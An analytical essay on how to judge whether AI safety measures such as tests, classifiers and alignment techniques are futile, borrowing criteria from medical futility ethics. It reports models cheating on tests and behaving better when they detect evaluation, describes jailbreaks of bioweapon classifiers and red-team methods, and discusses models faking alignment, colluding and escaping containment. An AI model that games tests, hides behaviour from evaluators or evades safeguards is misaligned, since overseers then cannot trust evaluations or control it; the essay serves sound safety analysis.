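# Criteria for judging a proposed AI safety measure futile

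## What it means to call a safety measure futile

AI safety measures are the tests, filters, access rules and other precautions that developers and governments use to try to find and reduce the risks of AI systems. Some turn out not to be worth having, for quite different reasons.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. A low score on such a test may come from an honest model or from one that behaves well only in tests, and nobody can tell which from the score.

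Suppose, by contrast, that a company adds a filter to its chatbot that blocks nearly every request for help in making a virus more dangerous. It also blocks so many requests from vaccine researchers and medical students that they stop using the chatbot for their work.

Only the test is futile. It cannot do the job its designers gave it, and more money will not help while the design stays the same. The filter does its job, but the complaint is that too much research is lost as a result. Evidence of how models behave inside and outside the test can show that it is useless. To judge the filter, someone has to weigh the value of the lost research against the harm averted, and an engineer has no special standing to do that. A reviewer who confuses the two complaints might recommend dropping both measures as futile. That reviewer will probably collect the wrong evidence, and might also decide a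 question that is someone else's to decide.

### Mitigations, evaluations and four verdicts

A mitigation is a measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that train some of the most capable AI models, gives user verification, tiered access, staged deployment and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) as examples. The Forum also counts help that developers give to outsiders, such as early-warning systems that let governments prepare their own defences.

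An evaluation is a test of an AI system whose result should inform a decision, such as whether to release it. It is useful only if its result could change that decision, so it fails if the result would be the same whatever the model was like. One common cause of failure is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic has admitted its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken those tests as evidence.

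The distortion can also make a model look less safe than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real use. All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In many runs the model guessed wrongly what the test was about, and those runs had the worst results. The match between the test and real use was approximate and six models is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that recognizes a test will behave better in it.

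A reviewer who finds a mitigation or an evaluation wanting can reach one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly futile | Unable to achieve the stated aim under any conditions that could arise | A filter on a developer's website, meant to stop all misuse of a model that anyone can already download and run without the filter |
| Futile in practice | So unlikely to achieve the stated aim, on the evidence of trials, that it falls below a threshold set in advance | Training meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, which hired attackers get round in almost every attempt |
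| Conditionally futile | Unable to achieve the stated aim unless something else changes, such as other developers adopting the measure too | One company's refusal to sell a dangerous capability that its rivals go on selling |
| Disproportionate | Able to achieve the aim, at a cost greater than the benefit justifies | The filter that stops dangerous virus research and much harmless research with it |

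Whether a safety measure is futile depends on what it is meant to achieve. For example, a website's filter is futile as a way to stop all misuse of a downloadable model, but it may work well for keeping children who use the website away from violent material.

A verdict of futility also applies only to a particular model at a particular time. The line that cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The same test could therefore be worthless for one model and still informative for the one before it. For Fable 5.2, the evidence leans towards "futile in practice", at least for tests built as obvious temptations. The model hardly cheated on most of a wider set of such temptations, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. But peralice did the work in a couple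 of days and calls it very tentative, and few real tests contain such a blunt announcement.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran into the same difficulty with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment (behaviour badly at odds with what the developer intends). But the model remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. A forum essay, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, complains that Anthropic buried this as a footnote when it should have raised an alarm. The complaint is fair, but Apollo did not say that testing the model was hopeless. It was commenting on the tests as they stood, which leaves open that better ones would work.

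AI safety seems to have no definition of futility of its own. The closest published argument concerns measures that backfire. *AI Safety* (2024) begins with a rock climber for whom chalk is dangerous because it gets her higher before she falls. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that is growing more powerful. If a failure does more damage the more powerful the system is, and a safety measure is certain to delay the first failure until the system is more powerful, then the measure lowers expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) and nobody should install it.

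The argument assumes that failure is inevitable, which is open to doubt. If the measure has a decent chance of preventing failure altogether, or if people use the extra time to prepare, its benefits could outweigh its harms. Even where the argument holds, the measure is disproportionate rather than futile, because it postpones failure as its designers intended.

Criteria for judging an AI safety measure futile therefore have to come from several other fields, including statistics and economics. Medicine is the place to look for the meaning of "futile".

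### Futile treatment in medicine

Doctors have argued over futile treatment since the late 1980s. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri (2016), in *Medical futility and its challenges*, reviewed 89 articles and found two accounts of how the argument began. In the first, technology had started to keep dying patients alive with no hope of curing their illness, and doctors wanted grounds for stopping. In the second, patients who had won the right to refuse treatment began requesting treatments that their doctors thought useless, and doctors wanted a term that would justify refusing. Some of the literature describes this more critically, as an attempt by doctors to regain lost authority.

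The most cited definition in that review comes from Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen, who proposed two tests in 1990. Under the quantitative test, doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it has been useless in the last 100 cases known to them from their own experience, colleagues or published data. Later accounts, such as *Expensive care?*, set the threshold at a chance of success below 1 per cent, although 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent.

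Under the qualitative test, a treatment is futile if its outcome is not worth having, even if it produces that outcome every time. This includes treatment that merely preserves permanent unconsciousness or cannot end the patient's dependence on intensive care. Schneiderman and his colleagues distinguished an effect on part of the body from a benefit the patient can appreciate. Resuscitation that restarts the heart of someone who will never wake has an effect but, in their view, no benefit.

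In *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope et al., 2015), five American and European critical-care societies narrowed the term "futile" to the rare treatments that cannot accomplish their intended physiological goal. They tell clinicians not to provide these treatments. They call a treatment "potentially inappropriate" if it has at least some chance of producing the effect the patient wants, but clinicians believe that competing ethical considerations justify withholding it. The societies send intractable disagreements about potentially inappropriate treatments to a formal review process.

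The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* follows the same division and uses the phrase "strictly futile". Its examples include an antimicrobial drug against a pathogen known to resist it, and resuscitation after a cardiac arrest caused by massive bleeding that nobody can reverse. Giving such a treatment is always a mistake, technically and ethically. No deliberation is needed to rule it out, whereas a potentially inappropriate treatment calls for deliberation over the patient's values as well as the chance of success.

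The societies left the larger category vague. *Physicians' perspective on potentially non-beneficial treatment when assessing patients with advanced disease* points out that they gave no guidance on how much chance is enough. The Society of Critical Care Medicine, one of the five, later produced *Defining futile and potentially inappropriate interventions* because the joint statement had offered examples but no clear definition. A definition that *Admission to intensive care* calls compelling covers patients whom nobody can reasonably expect to survive outside acute care, or to recover enough brain function to perceive the benefits of treatment. This is very nearly the qualitative test of 1990 and makes the same judgement about which outcomes are worth having, but under a label that reflects that people may contest it.

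Three of the four AI verdicts derive fairly directly from medical concepts. "Strictly futile" uses the societies' narrow definition but replaces the physiological goal with the measure's stated aim. "Futile in practice" comes from the quantitative test, although under the 2015 statement, a treatment with a small chance of success would not count as futile. The AI verdict keeps the word because a measure that fails in trial after trial is a different problem from one that works but imposes excessive burdens, and a reviewer needs different evidence for each. "Disproportionate" covers much of what the societies call potentially inappropriate.

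"Conditionally futile" has only a rough parallel, which comes from psychiatry. *Moral Intuitions About Futility as Prompts for Evaluating Goals* (Westermair and Trachsel, 2023) distinguishes futile treatment plans from promising ones that cannot be implemented, for example because money is lacking or the law forbids them. It assesses futility under ideal circumstances, so such obstacles do not make a plan futile. A single AI company, however, may be able to implement a measure in full and still achieve nothing because its rivals carry on as before. Both a promising plan that lacks resources and a conditionally futile measure give people a reason to work on what is preventing success.

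### The value judgement inside the word

Critics of the concept of medical futility say that the word seems to offer a neutral finding of fact, but no definition provides one. Truog, Brett and Frader (1992) wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled". In a letter headed *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, a correspondent who had studied physicians at a Harvard teaching hospital agreed that the term too often obscures the value choices in a decision to end treatment.

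One of those choices is how small a chance is too small. The medical facts give no reason to set the cut-off at 100 cases rather than 50 or 500, and a patient who would take a one-in-200 chance has not miscalculated. Westermair and Trachsel, who defend the concept, accept that any cut-off is a value judgment.

The other choice is which goal counts, and it causes most of the disputes in patient care. Veatch and Spicer, in *Physicians Should Not Be Allowed To Refuse to Treat*, say that in virtually all cases of supposedly futile care, the two sides agree about what the treatment will do but disagree about whether that effect is worth anything. The American Medical Association's ethics council (CEJA) conceded in *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* that the meaning of futility "inherently involves a value judgment".

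In *Is Futility a Futile Concept?* (1995), Baruch Brody and Amir Halevy reviewed the available definitions of medical futility and rejected them all. They wanted a definition to be precise, usable before treatment, acceptable to society, applicable to a reasonable number of cases, and independent of whether the patient or family agreed. Precise definitions tend to cover very few cases, while definitions broad enough to be useful tend to bring in contested views about what makes a life worth prolonging.

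The usual reply is that the narrow definition hides the least. It needs no cut-off, since it covers only treatments with no chance of achieving their goal, and it requires someone to state that goal openly so that others can object. Truog and Brody, two of the concept's best-known critics, both put their names to the 2015 statement, so they apparently accepted this restricted use of the word.

The narrow definition, which judges a treatment by its physiological effect, also assumes that this effect is the right goal, and that can be a bad choice. Many specialists once pressed for tight control of blood sugar in type 2 diabetes because they assumed that lower readings meant healthier patients. The treatment lowered the readings, but large trials then found that it failed to reduce cardiovascular harm and raised the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Safety engineers can make the same mistake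 if they judge a filter by how many known attack prompts it blocks. The filter may block all of them without reducing misuse, because attackers write new prompts.

The critics are right that the value judgements cannot be removed, but that does not mean the word "futile" should be dropped. Some philosophers hold that everyone understands "futile" to mean "useless", and that the difficulty lies in applying it to cases. That seems about right for AI as well, and it suggests asking whether a dispute is about facts or aims. Reviewers who disagree about whether a filter stops attacks need more testing, but testing will not settle whether stopping those attacks is what matters. The four verdicts help by placing each value judgement in the stated aim, the threshold, or the weighing of drawbacks against benefits. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a reviewer who already knows the results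 can always choose one that makes the measure pass or fail.

Westermair and Trachsel use the term "pseudo-futility" for plans that would work but that a professional judges futile out of pessimism or moral disapproval. Their example is repeat heart surgery for people whose infection came from injecting drugs. Surgeons sometimes refuse it as futile because the patient may well inject again, even though the operation readily cures the current infection. An engineer reasons in much the same way when they refuse to fix a known weakness in a model because attackers will soon find another. The fix may be a poor use of time, but it isn't futile, because it closes the weakness.

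### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A patient's treatment mostly concerns one person. The patient gets both the benefit and the side effects, and the patient or the family can say whether the benefit is worth the side effects. An AI safety measure mostly protects third parties, who have no say in whether it is kept. If a filter keeps someone from building a weapon, the people it saves will never know. Meanwhile, the developer and its customers deal with the filter's drawbacks every day.

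The numerical thresholds used in medicine don't carry over to AI safety measures. A resuscitation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success may be called futile partly because 99 patients go through a painful and useless procedure for each one who benefits. The same group of patients bears the burden and stands to benefit, and each attempt can save at most one life. A safety measure with a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing thousands of deaths may be well worth adopting. So a reviewer can follow the medical practice of using a threshold that everybody knows beforehand, but can't use the medical number.

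The roles are also reversed. In a typical hospital dispute, a family demands treatment and a doctor wants to refuse it. In an AI company, the party most tempted to call a measure futile is often the one that would have to pay for it. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri record a similar worry in medicine, that hospitals will label essential treatments futile to cut costs, but there a relative at the bedside can at least protest.

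The contrast is not absolute, since Veatch and Spicer acknowledge that care thought futile appears to use up scarce resources that other patients may need. Psychiatry is closer to the AI case than intensive care is. Westermair and Trachsel describe patients with severe mental illness who cannot make the decision themselves, have left no valid instructions and have no close relations to speak for them. Clinicians then have to judge what is in the patient's best interest while knowing very little about the patient's values, and they cannot avoid the judgement by declining to make it. A reviewer of an AI safety measure is usually in the same position, but has to judge on behalf of a great many people at once.

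## Stating what the measure is for and what it would add

CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tried. It also reports that the Institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general trick for getting past a model's safety rules, and now need longer. A reviewer who wanted unbreakable safeguards would call these futile, while one who wanted to slow attackers down would say they are improving.

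Before looking at any evidence, a reviewer needs a written statement of the harm the measure is meant to address, what actor or failure causes that harm, how large an effect the measure aims for, and what the situation would be without the measure.

### The four entries

Judging whether a measure is futile requires knowing what harm it should prevent, whom it should stop, how large an effect is expected, and what would happen without it. If nobody has named the harm, a biology filter can earn credit for blocking homework questions. If nobody has named the actor, one side will test the filter against teenagers while the other objects that it cannot stop a state laboratory. Without an expected size of effect, people can cite a single blocked request as success or a single leak as failure. Without a description of what would happen otherwise, the measure gets credit for preventing harm that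 other safeguards would have stopped or that nobody was going to attempt.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process in which developers first state what their safeguards have to achieve, preferably specifying the threat actors and their assumptions. Some developers have published much less. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticizes xAI for announcing "filters" against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons without explaining what the word meant. Without that explanation, outsiders have no grounds for judging whether the filters are useful or futile.

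Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains most of what a reviewer would need to fill in the four entries for one measure, the classifiers used with the company's stronger models. These are separate AI models that screen requests and replies in real time and block those that would help someone make a biological weapon.

| Entry | What to write | Example: a classifier that screens requests for help with biological weapons |
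|---|---|---|
| Harm | The event that the measure should make rarer or milder | Mass deaths from a known pathogen that could start a pandemic |
| Actor or failure | Who or what would cause the harm, with what skills and resources | An individual or small group with a basic technical education, little money and months to spend |
| Size of effect | A figure that the measure could fail to reach | The project takes at least 90 days longer, and public universal jailbreaks work on no more than one day in five |
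| Situation without the measure | What would happen with every other safeguard left in place | The model's training still makes it refuse openly harmful requests, but attackers can find jailbreaks for that training on the web. They also have textbooks and other companies' models |

The 90-day figure is invented. One day in five is the upper end of what Anthropic said in 2025 it expected.

The choice of actor can change the answer. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon requires. If that judgement is right, and the company holds it with some uncertainty, a classifier has more to prevent among amateurs than among people designing something new. Well-resourced groups still matter, because three months earlier Anthropic had said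 that the preceding model, Mythos 5, could significantly help them if it had no safeguards. A reviewer worried about such groups should fill in a second form for them, since 90 days may make little difference to a team with salaries and a laboratory.

The last entry is the hardest to support with evidence. In a trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, though every participant made errors that counted as critical failures. The 38-point gap is what the model added to the internet, so all the safeguards together could remove at most that much on this test. The classifier's share is smaller if refusal training would have stopped some of the requests. Anthropic thinks that refusal training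 alone would stop few determined people, because jailbreaks that defeat it are easy to find. If that is right, most of the reduction would come from the classifier, but the trial didn't test this.

### One classifier, two verdicts

If the aim is to stop every misuse by anyone, the classifier is strictly futile. Anthropic switches it off for vetted users, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, so it would not stop a thief who stole one of their access keys. Paid testers have also found jailbreaks that get past it. Improving the classifier would not remove these exemptions, and if the published proofs that perfect safeguards are impossible are correct, no redesign could achieve this aim.

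A measure may instead aim to raise the time and skill an amateur needs to build a weapon. Anthropic expects a weapons project to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers. A jailbreak is not much use for such a project if it works only for an afternoon or makes the model's answers vaguer and less accurate. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the company learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifiers, although it offered up to $45,000 for new ones and more than 100 hackers a month were looking.

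This evidence favours the classifier, but it comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic also paid firms to search criminal forums. They found nothing, but Anthropic admits this may only mean that they failed to get into the right forums. An attacker also may not need months of help, since someone might extract a complete plan in one session and work from that. Still, the classifier may well succeed at the second aim, whether or not that justifies the computing it uses and the research it blocks.

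Developers do not always say whether a measure is meant to prevent misuse or only to make it harder. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's standard aims to prevent misuse by making models "harder to use for catastrophic harm". A critic can therefore judge the standard by whether it prevents misuse, and the company can reply that it only promised to make misuse harder.

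### Safeguards as a cost to the attacker

A claim that a safety measure makes misuse harder needs a unit of difficulty. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the attacker's time. Its example is a developer who wants to show that releasing an AI assistant adds little to the risk of some large-scale harm. It counts only attempts that last more than two weeks and are made by novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

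The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team with a financial incentive to break the safeguards then tries to get the assistant to answer them. This gives a curve for each tester relating hours of effort to requests answered. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer leaves it open and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new one. The developer measures that time in a separate test.

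These curves go into a model with the following variables. The values on the right are invented, to show how it works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | 10 |
| D | Damage from one successful attempt | 1,000 deaths |
| T | Time that an attacker will put in | 30 per cent last 60 days, 8 per cent last 150 days, 2 per cent last 300 days |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | 10 per cent from day 300, zero before |
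| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | 10 per cent from day 60, zero before |
| Q | Harmful requests per day when nothing blocks them | 5 |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | 90 days for 300 requests |
| p_post(t) | The chance of success with the safeguarded assistant | Follows from the rows above |

In each situation, the expected damage per year is

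R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) is the probability density of T. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who give up early and attackers who keep going. Safeguards enter the model by stretching the time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who could have made 300 requests in 60 days now needs 60 + 90 = 150 days to get equally far.

With no assistant, 2 per cent of attackers spend the necessary 300 days and a tenth of those succeed, so the expected number of deaths is 10 × 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 20 a year. An assistant without safeguards cuts the time to 60 days, which 30 per cent of attackers will spend, and expected deaths rise to 300 a year. With safeguards, expected deaths are 80 a year. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, which here is 60 deaths a year. The same subtraction for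 the assistant without safeguards gives 280.

These safeguards have prevented 220 of the 280 deaths that the assistant would have added, because most attackers give up before spending the extra 90 days it takes to get past them. A red team's report on the safeguards would still look bad, since anyone who does spend the 90 days gets every answer.

A developer can use the uplift figure to judge whether the assistant is safe enough to release. Someone deciding whether to keep the classifier needs to know how much it lowers the risk when all the other safeguards are already in place. The same curves can supply both figures if the red team tests the system with the classifier on and off.

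The verdict can also depend on what share of attackers would last 150 days, which has nothing to do with the classifier. If that share is 25 per cent rather than 8 per cent, the death toll with safeguards is 250, and the safeguards have prevented only 50 deaths. Nobody can observe this percentage. Clymer and colleagues would get it from expert judgement, and they call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Choosing pessimistic values helps to avoid false reassurance but, as they acknowledge, can lead to false alarms.

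They also make six simplifying assumptions, some of which they say are false. One is that attempts are independent. In practice, if one attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, the others no longer have to find their own, and E(r) drops sharply for all of them at once. In a simulation of that event, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, which leaves time to act if the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month. The delay exists only because the simulated attackers need a long time to cause harm. For harms that take a handful of requests or a few days' work, the authors doubt that a developer could respond in time, and a reviewer shouldn't use the model for those harms.

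### What another layer adds

Few developers rely on a single safeguard, so the usual decision is whether to add one to an existing set or remove one. That decision depends on the measure's marginal contribution, the difference it makes when added to the other measures in place.

Suppose that two layers each let through 20 per cent of attempts. If their failures are independent, 4 per cent of attempts (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. A proposed third layer stops half of all attempts. If its failures are independent of the others', it also stops half of the remaining attempts, and 2 per cent get through. If it fails wherever the first two both fail, 4 per cent still get through, because the other layers would already have stopped everything it stops. Testing the third layer on its own would show that it stops 50 per cent of attempts in both cases.

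A layer that stops more attempts on its own can add less protection to a system that already has other layers. Suppose two existing layers together let through 4 per cent of attempts. A third layer that stops 90 per cent of all attempts adds nothing if the 10 per cent it misses include everything that gets past the first two. If the third layer instead stops only 30 per cent, but does so independently of the others, the share that gets through falls from 4 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

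Testers should measure a new layer's marginal contribution by trying it on attempts that have already beaten the existing layers. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing controls both singly and in combination. Single tests help locate a weak component. Combined tests can expose vulnerabilities that appear only when components interact, and they are the tests that show whether an extra layer is redundant.

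Attackers can also try again. If each try is independent, an attacker needs 25 tries on average to get through when the leak is 4 per cent, and 50 when it is 2 per cent. Over 50 tries, the chance of at least one success is 87 per cent with the larger leak and 64 per cent with the smaller. The third layer therefore doubles the average number of tries needed, but reduces the chance of success over 50 tries by only about a quarter. Whether that is enough depends on the measure's aim and on whether the attacker loses an account along the way.

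Real layers are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic reports that many of the jailbreaks its testers found exploit overlapping weaknesses. It sees this as good news because one repair may fix several weaknesses, including undiscovered ones. But the overlap is also a reason to doubt that a second classifier, trained in much the same way, would catch what the first one missed.

One of Anthropic's layers, planned in May 2025, was to run more powerful classifiers offline over past conversations to identify jailbreaks that people were using. By February 2026 Anthropic had de-emphasised this monitoring because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". The monitoring may have found nothing new, in which case it added almost nothing to the other layers. It could equally have found things that nobody had time to follow up, in which case the follow-up was at fault.

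A reviewer also has to check that the existing layers are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Any calculation that counted the filters as a layer was wrong for those conversations.

### Alignment techniques that fail together

The same problem affects measures against misbehaviour by the AI system itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts from a calculation like the one above. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the risk stays at 10 per cent and nine of the ten add nothing.

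To see which case is closer to the truth, they took seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making a system behave as people intend:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where another model does the rating from written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
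- debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the results.

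They then listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail and rated each technique against each condition, using the literature and argument, without experiments. The table below regroups their ratings by condition.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail under it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot pay the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
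| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
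| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical ratings, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A developer who combines all three therefore has much less protection than one would expect from three techniques, yet these are the ones developers can add most cheaply to their present training methods. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because each covers conditions that defeat the other. Both remain vulnerable to the last condition, though, and nobody knows whether debate will work in practice. Dung and Mai conclude that research money should often go to a technique with unusual weaknesses, even if it is less reliable than the alternatives.

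The principle is sound, but the ratings are too rough to justify rejecting any particular technique. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their summary table rates iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. More importantly, two techniques that could each fail under some condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, and yes-or-no ratings can't show how often they would. A reviewer can use the ratings to choose which joint failures to test for first.

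### Aims set too high, and aims lowered afterwards

Even a complete form can be rigged, for example by setting the aim so high that any measure would fail. The AI Security Institute makes this mistake in its own example, where it turns a company rule against malicious cyber attacks into the requirement that "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" carry them out. If that requirement is read literally, one successful attacker proves the safeguards futile. Anyone who wants to get rid of a measure can write its aim this way and then produce a jailbreak.

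The opposite error is to lower the aim after seeing the results, until no measure could fail. Suppose a company wanted its classifier to delay amateurs by 90 days, but the red team got through in three. The company then announces that the classifier "deters casual misuse". That is probably true, but it would have been true of almost any classifier. The company can get the same effect less visibly by changing one of the other entries. It might assume a less patient attacker, or compare the classifier with having no safeguards when the model already had several.

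Aims sometimes have to change, for instance when a new model is more capable. The developer should then fill in a new form with a new date and keep the record that the measure failed the old one. Anthropic did part of this in its February report. It repeated its earlier forecast that public universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and compared it with what had happened since. It was less precise about repairs to the jailbreaks that its own testers found, which took "longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not say how long it had hoped repairs would take, so readers cannot tell how far it missed its aim.

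## Checking whether the measure could ever work

Once the aim is written down, a reviewer can ask whether anything could achieve it. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as with the website filter for a model that anyone can download. Critics of AI safety measures also cite mathematical proofs. A valid proof that applied to the measure would make a trial unnecessary, since no amount of engineering could overturn it.

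It is easy to think such proofs rule out more than they do. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. Those tools can still trisect a right angle. Someone who puts two marks on the ruler can trisect any angle, and a carpenter who can tolerate an error of half a millimetre can use an approximate method. So before relying on a proof, a reviewer should ask exactly what it rules out, whether its assumptions hold for the system in question, and whether the measure needs what it rules out.

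### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. Containment here means that a control program stops the machine whenever running it would harm people, and lets it run otherwise.

Their proof builds on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing showed that no program can correctly predict which will happen for every program and every input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is that it will finish and stopping if the prediction is that it won't. The prediction would be wrong either way. Predicting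 whether a program will finish is called the halting problem, and computer scientists call it "undecidable" because no program can answer it correctly in every case.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose someone has written a program, Harm, that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
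2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. If T finishes, HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches it, and T cannot hurt anyone itself because it is cut off. So HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and only then.
4. Give HaltHarm to Harm, with T and I as the input. If Harm reports harm, T finishes. If Harm reports no harm, T runs for ever.
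5. T and I could be anything, so Harm has solved the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can do that, so nobody can write Harm.

This concerns programs in general. Extending it to a superintelligent machine rests on three assumptions: that the machine could simulate any program, that the state of the world could supply it with any input, and that it has at least one way of harming people. A program to control the machine would then have to do what Harm does.

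The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, called "such containment" impossible in its abstract. The journal version narrowed this to "total containment" and conceded that approximate checks are possible, though at best they would leave an arbitrarily small but positive rate of error. The Max Planck Society publicized the paper under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes far beyond the theorem.

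The paper's definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires the checker to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A more cautious checker could refuse to run anything it cannot prove harmless. It would block many harmless programs, but as long as its proofs were correct, it would never release a harmful one. The theorem doesn't rule out this checker, because the definition doesn't cover checkers that block harmless programs.

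The theorem also places no limit on when the harm occurs, so HaltHarm counts as harmful even if T takes a trillion years to finish. Someone who only needs to know whether a program will reach the harmful routine within its first million steps can find out by running an isolated copy for that many steps.

### Programs that someone can check

The most direct reply came a month later from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which is not peer reviewed, points out that engineers check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, researchers have proved that an operating system does what its designers specified. An AI system could also be built so that it never runs arbitrary programs.

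Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that engineers can prove things about restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but say this cannot help with a superintelligence, which is written in a general-purpose programming language and takes the whole world as its input. The point about the language is weak, since a program that prints one line and stops can be written in the same language. Their point about the input is stronger, especially for AI agents that write and run their own code, which come much closer to running arbitrary programs than train-scheduling software does. CSER also grants that a program can be too complicated to predict in practice, even when no theorem shows that prediction is impossible.

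*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted class of systems that includes ordinary neural networks. Such a network carries out a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always finishes. Its input also has a fixed length of L bits, so a checker with a rule for judging outputs could try all 2^L possible inputs. Whether the network ever breaks the rule is therefore decidable.

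Checking this way is also hopeless. A message of 40 characters, at eight bits each, takes 320 bits, so there are 2^320, or about 10^96, possible messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable check may not be feasible. They suggest finding better ways to divide up the inputs, or applying the rule to each output as it appears instead of checking in advance. If an output breaks the rule, the system sends a harmless stock reply instead, which guarantees that no output that breaks the rule is released.

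This is a real guarantee, but it is only as good as the rule. Nobody has a rule that correctly sorts every possible reply into harmful and harmless, and Melo and colleagues say that writing one is the main difficulty. They compare their design with Anthropic's classifiers, which learned from examples what to block. If a developer used a classifier in place of the rule, the developer could promise only that users never see what the classifier rejects. Trials would be needed to find out whether it rejects the right things.

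The guarantee that the network will finish can also disappear when someone uses it as an agent. An agent calls the model repeatedly until the task is done, which may never happen, so a judge that waits for a final output may wait forever. Stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues add that guaranteed stopping makes it possible for a program to determine whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make the system aligned.

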